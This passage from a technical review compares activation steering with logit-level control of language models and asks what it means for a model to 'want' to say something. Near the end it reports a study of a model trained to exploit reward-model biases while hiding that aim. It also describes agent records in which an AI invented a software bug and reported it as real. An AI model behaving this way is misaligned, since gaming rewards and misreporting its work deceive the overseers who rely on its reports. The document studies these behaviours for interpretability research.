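On strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and actual tipping points at 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was 0.98 in a Qwen model, 0.97 in a Gemma model and 0.98 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It was lower, at 0.87, for concepts that the model already favoured, such as an interest in science.

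Bigelow and colleagues use "belief" to mean P(c | x), the probability of the concept given the text, rather than a conviction that the model holds about the world. They assume that this probability equals the probability of the answer that fits the persona, which they read from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Because they do not measure belief separately from the answer, the good fit cannot be used to distinguish a change in an underlying belief from a change in the readiness to give certain answers.

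The design rules out a fixed bias towards "Yes" as the explanation. "No" was the fitting answer to half the statements, so such a bias would have raised the match on one half and lowered it on the other. To raise it on both halves, the model must combine the edited state with the content of the statement, which requires the indirect path. This is evidence that the edit affects how the model processes a question, although the experiment measured only the next answer.

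The account describes averages better than single prompts, and it applies only at moderate steering strengths. When α is too large, the answers approach chance level, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini.

### Vectors from just before the behaviour

A vector for emoji-heavy answers could come from states recorded while the model reads such an answer, or from states recorded just before it begins one. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared these sources in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built vectors for four kinds of behaviour: mentioning a given thing such as coffee, adopting a style or persona, refusing, and talking nonsense. They kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text used to build each vector and the positions where they recorded the states. They counted a trial as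 a success if another model judged that the output showed the behaviour and was still readable.

| Text behind the vector | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer alone | 22% | 20% |

The best vectors came from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour but contains no example of it, just before the model starts its answer. Vectors from the answers alone were among the weakest, even though the answers consist entirely of the behaviour.

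The 43% for averages over prompt and answer seems to contradict this pattern. Ye and colleagues explain that a model in the middle of an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis, so the average mixes both kinds of state. They tested this by estimating a direction from states just before the behaviour and using the projection formula above to remove it from the mixed vectors. Success fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma, from 53% to 33% in Qwen and from 23% to 15% in Llama.

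They also used 16 tasks that are complete once the answer is given, such as giving the antonym of a word. Vectors from just before the answer again worked far better than vectors from text that included it. This comparison also switched from the last token to an average, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of timing.

States just before a behaviour also contain unrelated information, such as the topic of the question. To remove it, Ye and colleagues ran the same final question and reply opening without the instruction or examples, and subtracted the resulting state. Compared with ordinary contrasting prompts, this raised the success rate of mean vectors from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen. These are the best results over many layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. The advantage of the early states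 persisted when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

These results suggest that a good steering vector resembles the model's preparation for a behaviour more than its record of one that has already occurred. The edit therefore acts before the words are produced, but possibly only one word ahead. For example, one of the prompts for the concept "dog" ends with "Before bed, I like to settle down with my", where the model's state may simply contain a strong prediction of the next word. Such preparation does not require an aim that lasts beyond the next few words, and the experiments do not test for one.

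### Effects on other behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector that steers one behaviour leaves others roughly unchanged. They studied 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, 47 to 52 per model, and applied each at five strengths to 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to angry complaints. A separate model scored every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and the researchers measured how each score changed with steering strength.

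Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

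A single axis from elaborate to terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variance in the effects. At the elaborate end, the model takes more initiative and explains in more depth. The axis reflects more than length, which accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects.

The effects are often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. It explained at most 23% of the variation in the effects.

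Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating what the later layers do to a vector. From ordinary, unsteered text they fitted a matrix M that predicts the state a few layers further up from the state at the edited layer. They also fitted a probe r for each behaviour, a direction that predicts the behaviour's score from the later state. The forecast for the effect of vector v on that behaviour is

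effect ∝ (Mv) · r

For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast using M got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Forecasts that compared v with r directly, without M, were less accurate. A vector's side effects therefore depend partly on how later layers transform it, which is consistent with the indirect path.

The study shows that steering usually changes more than its target, but the number of behaviours that change is not enough to show whether an edit has altered anything like an intention. A general shift towards elaborate prose would alter many scores at once without giving the model a new aim. Logit-level control can also have side effects. For example, the bias towards elementary words also shortened the sentences.

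## When the two kinds of control give the same text

In one case, a vector and a bias are the same edit. A vector added after the top layer has only its direct path to the logits. In the film example, adding (2, 0) to the final state raises the probability of "good" from 0.07 to 0.55. Another operator could leave the state alone, add 2 to the logits of "good" and "fine" and subtract 2 from those of "bad" and "awful", with exactly the same result. If W is the matrix of unembedding vectors, then

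W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

Wv does not depend on the state h, so the vector adds the same four numbers to the logits after every text. The two kinds of control don't differ at later positions either, because the final state is never stored in the cache.

In real models, the equality is exact only if the vector is added after the final normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave normalisation out of the simplified model in which they prove most of their results, but include it in their formula for real transformers. A common form of it divides the state by its root mean square. Suppose the state in another context is (−3, 1), which normalisation turns into (−1.34, 0.45). If the operator adds (2, 0) before normalisation, the state becomes (−1, 1), which normalisation leaves unchanged. The logit of "good" rises by 0.89 and that of "bad" falls by 0.34, but that of "awful" rises by 0.21, and its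 probability rises from 0.57 to 0.64. The favourable vector has made "awful" more likely because it shortened the state, which made the intensity component larger after normalisation. The matching logit edit therefore varies from one context to the next.

### Copying a steered model with a logit edit

Vectors in lower layers also have an indirect path through the layers above, so a fixed bias cannot reproduce them in general. A logit edit that may change with the context can. Let z(v | x) be the logit of token v after text x in the unsteered model, and z′(v | x) the logit in the steered model. The required edit is the difference:

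Δ(v | x) = z′(v | x) − z(v | x)

After any text, adding Δ to the unsteered logits gives z′, and therefore the steered model's next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the two systems produce every text with the same probability.

In the film example, suppose the operator edits the valence at "was" in a middle layer. To copy this edit at the logit level, the operator has to add 2 to the logits of "good" and "fine" and subtract 2 from those of "bad" and "awful" after "The film was". Later, after "I would", the operator has to add 2 for "recommend" and subtract 2 for "avoid". If the prompt mentions a reader who collects terrible films, the signs for "recommend" and "avoid" may have to be reversed.

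No sample of text, however large, can therefore prove whether someone edited the logits or the representations, and neither can a complete list of next-token probabilities. Text can still rule out particular edits. For example, the persona answers that Bigelow and colleagues collected rule out a fixed bias towards "Yes". Text can also make steering the more plausible explanation, since few operators would design a separate logit edit for every context, but this inference relies on what operators usually do.

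Δ is hard to find. It is too large to store in a table, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 3.4 quadrillion texts of just three tokens. A program could instead compute Δ at each step by running a steered copy of the model next to the unsteered one and taking the difference between their logits. This still requires steering a model, though not the one that writes the text. (DExperts takes the same kind of difference, but between two differently trained models.) The argument therefore shows that the text alone does not reveal where the edit was made, but it does not show that logit-level control can produce the effects of steering without steering any model.

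Copying a logit bias with a vector is more limited. In the film example, adding a vector (a, b) to the final state changes the logits of "good", "fine", "bad" and "awful" by a + b, a, −a and b − a. The gap between "good" and "fine" and the gap between "awful" and "bad" therefore both change by b. A bias of −2 on "awful" alone changes only the second gap, so no vector can reproduce it.

The same constraint applies to large models because they have far more tokens than numbers in the state. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give typical sizes of about 50,000 tokens and 2,000 to 8,000 numbers. The rank of the unembedding matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output, cannot exceed the size of the state. A vector can therefore set the logits of at most a few thousand tokens independently, and these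 determine all the others. An edit in a lower layer has the same limit at any single step, because it affects the logits only through the final state. Neither edit can reproduce a strict mask, because a finite state cannot produce a logit of minus infinity.

Even a perfect copy leaves the writing model's cached states unedited. If both operators stop intervening after the adjective, the texts can diverge, because the head at "I would" reads the edited valence at "was" in the steered model but the original valence in the writing model. To keep the texts alike, the logit operator has to keep editing after the steering ends.

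### Vectors trained one layer at a time

How closely a real vector resembles a fixed bias depends on its layer. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of four models and trained one vector per layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the vectors raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 66% to 87%, the same as training all its weights. In the other combinations of model and problem set, the vectors scored between 7 points below and 8 points above full training.

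When every layer has a vector, it is hard to say what any one of them contributes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues therefore trained a single vector at one layer, then repeated the training for each other layer. The average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| What they trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
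| Vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9% |
| Vector at a middle layer (number 14, counting from 0) | 40.0% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| All weights | 43.8% |

The last-layer vector produced about half of the gain from full training, although it can only act as a bias on the logits. It aligned best with the unembedding matrix's column for "To". Its largest effect was to raise the probability of this word at the start of the answer, as in "To solve this". When Sinii and colleagues instead added "To" to the end of each prompt and left the model unsteered, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from re-entry, because the unedited model solved more problems once "To" was in the text.

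In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect and mainly promoted "Step". When the program always chose the top-scoring token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector promotes the same tokens at every position, which may do harm after the opening word. Its effect on the probabilities still varies, because a fixed bias changes a token's probability most when that probability is not already close to 0 or 1.

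The vectors from the other layers worked differently. Sinii and colleagues computed the average change each vector caused in the final state and compared these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen, the changes caused by vectors from all layers but the last had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the change caused by the last-layer vector.

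They also measured how much the effect of one vector varies from token to token. Just after the edit, the change in the residual stream was nearly the same for every token. It varied more in the following layers, as one would expect if those layers respond to context, but it always kept a common component. By the top of the network it was more uniform again. A vector in a middle layer thus seems to combine a common push on the logits with adjustments for context. The similarities do not measure how much each part contributes to the gain in accuracy.

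Because of these adjustments, multiplying a lower-layer vector by the unembedding matrix gives a result that is hard to interpret. In the earlier paper, this method linked a layer-2 vector, trained on grade-school problems, to programming terms and names such as "Switzerland". For layer 30 of 32, it gave "because" and "therefore", which fit the task better. The method shows a vector's whole effect, apart from the final normalisation, only for the last layer.

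### Different vectors, similar behaviour

Text does not reveal the site of an intervention, and it may not reveal the internal direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many different vectors at the same layer have the same effect on behaviour, so steering vectors are not *identifiable* from what a model writes. They approximate the effect of a small edit on the logits as

change in logits ≈ αJv

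The Jacobian J is a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each logit responds to each number in the edited state. If some direction u has no effect on the logits, then Ju = 0, and adding any multiple of u to the vector v leaves its effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

Suppose the film state had a third number for the length of the review, and all four unembedding vectors had a zero there. Adding (2, 0, 0) to the final state would then change the logits in the same way as adding (2, 0, 5). An observer could not tell from the text which vector the operator added, or whether the operator meant to edit length.

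The proof covers only the next token after a single prompt. The matrix J changes with the prompt, so a direction u that has no effect after one prompt may have an effect after another. To get the same behaviour everywhere, u must have no effect after any prompt, and the proof does not establish that such a direction exists. Even for a single prompt, u in a lower layer could leave the next token unchanged and still alter the cached state that later tokens depend on.

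Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They built vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added random directions at right angles to them. Classifiers scored the resulting texts for each trait. The scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they had set as the limit for a negligible difference. But when they repeated the comparison on other sets of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 in one setting, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

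Their measurements of the logits do not support exact equivalence. They compared how far the steering vector moved the logits with how far an added random direction of the same length moved them. The random direction moved them 54 to 84% as far in Llama and 85 to 105% as far in Qwen. These random directions clearly affect the output, even if they hardly affect a formality score.

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count the logits as evidence for equivalence, because adding a random direction to the vector changed the logits less than replacing the vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. However, replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length moves the state √2 times as far as adding the unrelated vector. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within the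 range measured in Qwen.

Their results show that a classifier score is weak evidence about which direction someone used, but behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Sinii and colleagues trained replacements for the vectors at layers 14 and 15, requiring each to be at right angles to the original, and neither matched the original's accuracy. This is compatible with the argument about J, under which an operator can add an ineffective direction to a vector but may still need the effective part.

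### Hybrid methods

Some methods edit internal states to achieve a goal defined on the output, while others use internal states to edit the output. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced PPLM, which adds a small scoring model to an existing language model. In its simplest form, the scoring model is a list of topic words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to them:

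score = log Σ P(w), summed over the words w on the list

PPLM then changes the cached keys and values to raise this score. At each step, it runs the language model forward to get the score and backward to find the gradient, which is the direction of change in the cache that would raise the score fastest. It moves the cache slightly in this direction, usually 3 to 10 times, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues chose the cache because predictions depend on earlier text only through it, and they describe the edits as gradual reinterpretations of the past.

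The language model next computes new probabilities P̃ from the edited cache. PPLM mixes them with the original probabilities P:

P_final(v) ∝ P̃(v)^g × P(v)^(1−g)

The weight g is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Taking logarithms turns the combination into a weighted average of the edited and unedited logits, z + gΔ, where z is the unedited logits and Δ is the edited logits minus z. PPLM uses both kinds of control at every step. It edits the model's internal states to obtain Δ, then adds most of Δ to the original logits.

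Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with word lists for seven topics. Human judges found 11% of GPT-2's ordinary texts on topic. Picking the best of several ordinary texts raised this to 16%, and PPLM's edits to the cache raised it to 47%. In a separate comparison, PPLM with selection reached 48%, against 36% for a method that reweights the output probabilities directly. They conclude that shifting meaning inside the model works better than reweighting the output. They also note that PPLM promotes related words that are not on the list. In one text about science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any listed word.

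The comparison tests only one simple way of reweighting, so it supports a narrower conclusion. The copying argument shows that a context-dependent logit edit could produce the same text as PPLM. The biases that An and colleagues took from word counts also promote many words at once, without editing any state. For positive or negative sentiment, cache edits alone succeeded in 40% of cases, slightly less often than selection alone at 42%, while using both succeeded in 74%. Cache edits alone also lowered fluency from 3.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale.

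DoLa takes the opposite route and uses internal states to edit the scores. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, pass the state of an earlier layer through the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final state, to get an early prediction. They choose the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and subtract its log-probability for each token:

score(v) = log P_final layer(v) − log P_early layer(v)

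One method subtracts an early layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's. The idea is that later layers add factual knowledge, so a word whose probability rises between the two layers is more likely to be true. Suppose the question is the capital of Washington State. An early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.4 and "Olympia" 0.1, and the final layer gives both 0.4. After the subtraction, "Olympia" is four times as likely as "Seattle". A mask removes any token that is less than a tenth as likely as the final layer's most likely token.

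On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of the 2023 LLaMA models' answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the early predictions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were almost flat. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over the tokens, was 11.75, and the maximum for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is about 11.76. Subtracting a flat prediction lowers every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities after the softmax unchanged.

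DoLa therefore made little difference on the trivia questions that Yu and colleagues used, raising accuracy from 67.0% to 67.3%. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of informative answers from 42% to 66% but lowered the share of true answers from 89% to 79%.

Yu and colleagues instead compare the full model with a copy that skips a few layers. The copy's predictions are less accurate but far from uniform, and their method, PruneCD, subtracts a multiple of the copy's log-probabilities from the full model's. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 77% to 81%. On TruthfulQA, 93% of answers were true and 85% informative, though Yu and colleagues had used questions from the same benchmark to choose which layers to skip. Skipping layers changes the copy's internal states, but the copy is used only for its scores, so the full model's internal states are unedited.

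With PPLM's cache edits, the internal change happens in the writing model itself. DoLa and PruneCD respond to context as flexibly as a vector in a middle layer, yet they leave no edited state behind:

| Method | Does the change in logits depend on context? | Can later positions read an edited state? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token bias | no | no |
| Vector after the last layer | only through the final normalisation | no |
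| Vector in a middle layer | yes | yes |
| PPLM | yes | yes |
| DoLa and PruneCD | yes | no |

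## What it could mean for a model to want to say something

Someone who says that steering changes what a model wants to say is claiming more than that the text changes, since a logit edit could produce the same text. What the claim amounts to depends on what "wanting" means. In the film example, the model gives "awful" a probability of 0.55 after "The film was". To say that this model wants to write "awful" could mean any of four things:

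- A *propensity* is the set of probabilities with which the untouched model would produce each continuation. In this sense the model wants to write "awful" because "awful" is its most likely next word.
- A *plan* is an internal state that represents upcoming content before the model writes it and helps cause it. The model might represent a harsh verdict from the start of the sentence and choose the earlier words to suit it.
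- A *goal* or preference guides choices across situations. The model would then criticise the film in a letter as well as in a review, and would find another way to do so if someone blocked the first.
- An *endorsed state* is one that the model reports as its own. When someone asks whether it meant "awful", the model says that it did.

A model can want to say something in one of these senses but not in others. A model that has to name a digit may favour 7 without having planned it, having any use for it, or endorsing it afterwards. A model may also plan to end a line with a word that a mask then prevents it from writing.

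### Intention in philosophy

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and the best-known accounts fit different meanings on this list. Under all of them, an intention requires more than a tendency, so a person who tends to say "um" does not necessarily intend to say it.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it is a request for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies, "I wasn't aware that I was doing that." Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Her account comes closest to the endorsed state, but it requires more than agreement after the fact, so a model that works out what it meant by rereading its own reply would not satisfy it.

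Donald Davidson added a causal condition in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He held that a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action at hand is of that kind. People can have a reason for what they do and still act for a different one, so Davidson argued that the reason that explains an action must also have caused it. By this standard, a model's fluent justification shows little unless the state it describes helped produce the words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite earlier work in which a language model added numbers and gave an account of its method that had little to do with how it reached the result.

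In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman distinguished intentions from strong desires by what intentions do. An intention settles what to do, prompts the person to look for means, and rules out conflicting options. For example, someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday buys a ticket and turns down a dinner at home that evening.

Daniel Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations. An observer who adopts this stance works out what the system should believe and desire, then predicts that it will act accordingly. The account fits goals best. It does not require any particular inner state, and it covers chess computers as well as people.

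### A test for intended outcomes

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a formal definition that researchers can test on machines. An agent intends to cause an outcome o with an action a if some other action a′ would be just as good for the agent once a′ was guaranteed to cause o too:

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with o guaranteed

Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If something else were certain to destroy the car, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will do so.

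The full definition allows for several outcomes at once. A donor may want to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, even if none of these alone would be reason enough to give. The set of outcomes must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as a subscription to the charity's newsletter.

Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that maximises expected utility under every change to its environment and switches actions only when the alternative is strictly better.

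In one test of the behavioural version, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user suggested a banana but continued if the user suggested an apple. By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple". In another test, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, which matches Bratman's point that someone who intends an end also intends the means.

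Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that adapts to changes may pass this test for intention. A thermostat that switches off the heating when sunshine has warmed the room would pass. The test can also misidentify what a model intends. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." It probably refused because the added sentence made the danger obvious, but under the test, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. To guarantee an outcome for a language model, a researcher usually has to add text to the prompt, and that text can change the reply for unrelated reasons.

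The behavioural version also cannot show whether it matters where an edit is made. It depends only on what a system does, so it would always give the same result for a steered model and a perfect logit-level copy of it. The version based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities could distinguish the two, but someone would first have to find those beliefs and utilities inside the model.

### Topics chosen before the first word

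A request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" leaves the topic to the model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested eight such prompts, on subjects from sports to philosophers, sampling 50 completions of each from an instruction-tuned model and 50 from its base model. On every prompt, the instruction-tuned model chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own, and mentioned fewer topics overall. The paper concludes that the instruction-tuned model commits to a topic before it writes its first token.

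The counts alone do not show that the model planned its answer in advance. A model that picks pizza nine times out of ten might settle on it only when it reaches that word, and the counts would be the same. They therefore measure a propensity, which a plan might or might not explain.

A second experiment bears more directly on plans. Asvin G. and Lindsey prefilled the reply with words such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to "Describe haggis". They then measured the entropy of the model's predictions over the next few hundred tokens. In the instruction-tuned model, entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open request for a food than when it followed the request to describe haggis. This held in all eight domains. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down what could follow.

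Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the foreign opening conflicts with a topic that the instruction-tuned model has already stored. A simpler explanation is that "Haggis is" may just be an unlikely way to begin after the open request, and the same paper reports that unlikely tokens raise entropy in general. When the researchers steered the model's states towards those that normally follow a surprising token, its predictions became less certain. A stronger test for a plan is to edit the planned content and see whether the text changes before that content is due.

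### Planned rhymes

Rhyming couplets allow such a test, since the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude chooses this word before it writes the rest of the line. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues edited such a plan with a tool they call the Jacobian lens.

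The lens estimates which words a state in a middle layer would, on average, lead the model to write, now or later. For each layer, the researchers compute a matrix

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the residual stream at that layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final state at the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 texts. To read a state h, they multiply it by J, normalise the result and apply the unembedding matrix, which gives a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to produce a word from whatever the state happens to do in one context.

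Each token has its own direction in the layer. To exchange one token for another, a program measures how much of the layer's state lies along each token's direction, swaps the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

The model received the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

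This fits the definition of a plan, since the state represented a later word and influenced what the model wrote before it. The example is not conclusive, because "morning" and "light" often occur together, so the direction for "light" may also promote "morning" directly. The plan is also small by Bratman's standards. It fixes an end and affects the means, but it covers only a few words, and the swap does not test whether the model would keep to it if something interfered.

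### Content that stays unspoken

A model can represent a word without being about to write it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and compared the states at each token of the sentence with a concept vector for the word. In every model, the similarity was greater when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Most models still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it.

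Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as directly instructing it to do so. Neutral remarks that mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums", had much less effect or none, so mentioning the word was not enough to produce the full difference.

In the Claude 3 models, the representation of aquariums was still above baseline in the final layer, where it could influence the next token. Lindsey compares this to a "motor impulse". In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, it faded to baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the output. These models represented aquariums but had almost no propensity to write the word and no plan to write it. Finding a concept in the middle layers is therefore not enough to show that a model wants to say it in any of the four senses.

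Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Jacobian lens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" in many layers, then the next piece of the sentence in the last few. The researchers call the states that can be formed by combining a few lens directions, typically no more than 25, the *J-space*. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

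The model can report what is in the J-space and reason with it. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" in the J-space changed its answer to "Rugby". They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the text.

Ordinary writing depends much less on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for that language's word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The words a model can most readily report may therefore have little to do with what it is writing.

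Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of consciousness they helped develop. According to the theory, people become conscious of information when their brains make it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels, since the J-space has limited capacity and the model uses its contents widely. They also list differences, including that the model has no recurrent loops within each pass through the network, no body, and no lasting memories of past conversations.

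An experiment that they helped inspire is more relevant to wanting. A passage implied France without naming it, and the model was told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the later layers of the J-space made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Dehaene and Naccache think that these layers may carry the intention to output a word. Such a push towards a particular token is close to a propensity, in the terms used here. Removing the direction from the earlier layers hardly affected naming, but it made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. The model seems to need a representation of a word to avoid it without the help of a mask.

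### Goals and reports

A goal has to persist across situations. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model was also trained to hide this aim. At the start of its replies, the lens often showed "reward" and "bias", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the lens readings for a model without this training. We would expect a goal to leave such a trace, but a goal must also guide choices, and these readings do not show that the representations caused the model to add chocolate.

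A model's reports about itself are different from its goals, but the two need not be independent. In another experiment, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers about honesty and other principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. They then tested it on records of tasks in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked only for a progress report. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for the ethics-related words that training had made more active brought it back up to 0.22. Training the model's answers about its principles had therefore also changed its conduct, apparently through internal representations that the two share.

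### Where the four meanings disagree

What a model wants to say depends on what we mean by "want", as three cases show. In the first, a mask forbids "awful" and the model writes "bad". In the second, someone forces the reply to begin with "yes" when the model would have said "no". In the third, a vector added at a middle layer makes the model talk about coffee. The table gives what the model wants to say in each case.

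| Meaning of "wants" | Banned "awful" | Forced "yes" | Steered towards coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | still "awful" | "no" at first; possibly a defence of "yes" once the word is in the text | not coffee, unless the vector counts as part of the model |
| Plan | whatever it was before the ban, at least at that step | the old plan at first; later states may form a new one | coffee, if the edited states represent it in advance and help cause it |
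| Goal | no change | no change, unless "yes" goes on to guide other choices | coffee, only if the model pursues it in different ways as the situation changes |
| Endorsed state | "bad", if the model says it meant it | "yes", if the model says it meant it | coffee, if the model says it meant it |

The model's switch to "bad" when the other word is banned does not show whether it had a plan or a goal. A model with the goal of criticising the film would produce "bad", but so would one that only gives high scores to several negative words.

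Whether a model wants to say a forced "yes" can depend on whether we judge by what it tended to say before the word or by what it tends to say after it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its reply with the option it had not preferred. The model argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases. When the prefill was a factual error or gave someone else an implausible preference, the model defended it in only 3% of cases. So what the model tends to say after a forced choice depends heavily on whether the text contains something it can recognise as wrong.

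The lens still suggested some conflict. "BUT" stood out in the readings just after the option the model had not preferred, much more than in the base model or after the other prefills. A trace of the old preference may therefore have survived while the model argued against it, but the readings do not show that this trace affected anything the model wrote. The arguments are also weak evidence of endorsement, because a model can defend a position without claiming it as its own.

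When a steering vector makes a model talk about coffee, whether this goes against the model's propensity depends on whether the vector counts as part of the model. If it does, the propensity itself has changed. Whether the model also has a plan depends on what the later layers do with the edited state. No layers follow the top one, so a vector added after it cannot give the model a plan.

The test by Ward and colleagues, in which GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana, could also check whether the steered model has a goal. The user would bring up coffee first. If the model still kept returning to coffee, then getting coffee into the conversation would not be its goal by this test, and "a constant push" would describe the vector better.

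### The view that there is only the distribution

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that saying a model "wants" something adds nothing to them. As Ward and colleagues note, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to these systems. The model's next-token probabilities contain every pattern in the text, including the favourite food, the hints about bananas, and the fact that "morning light" is a more likely ending than "coming light". If a logit-level copy matched a steered model perfectly, saying that only the steered model wants something would make no difference to anyone who talks to them.

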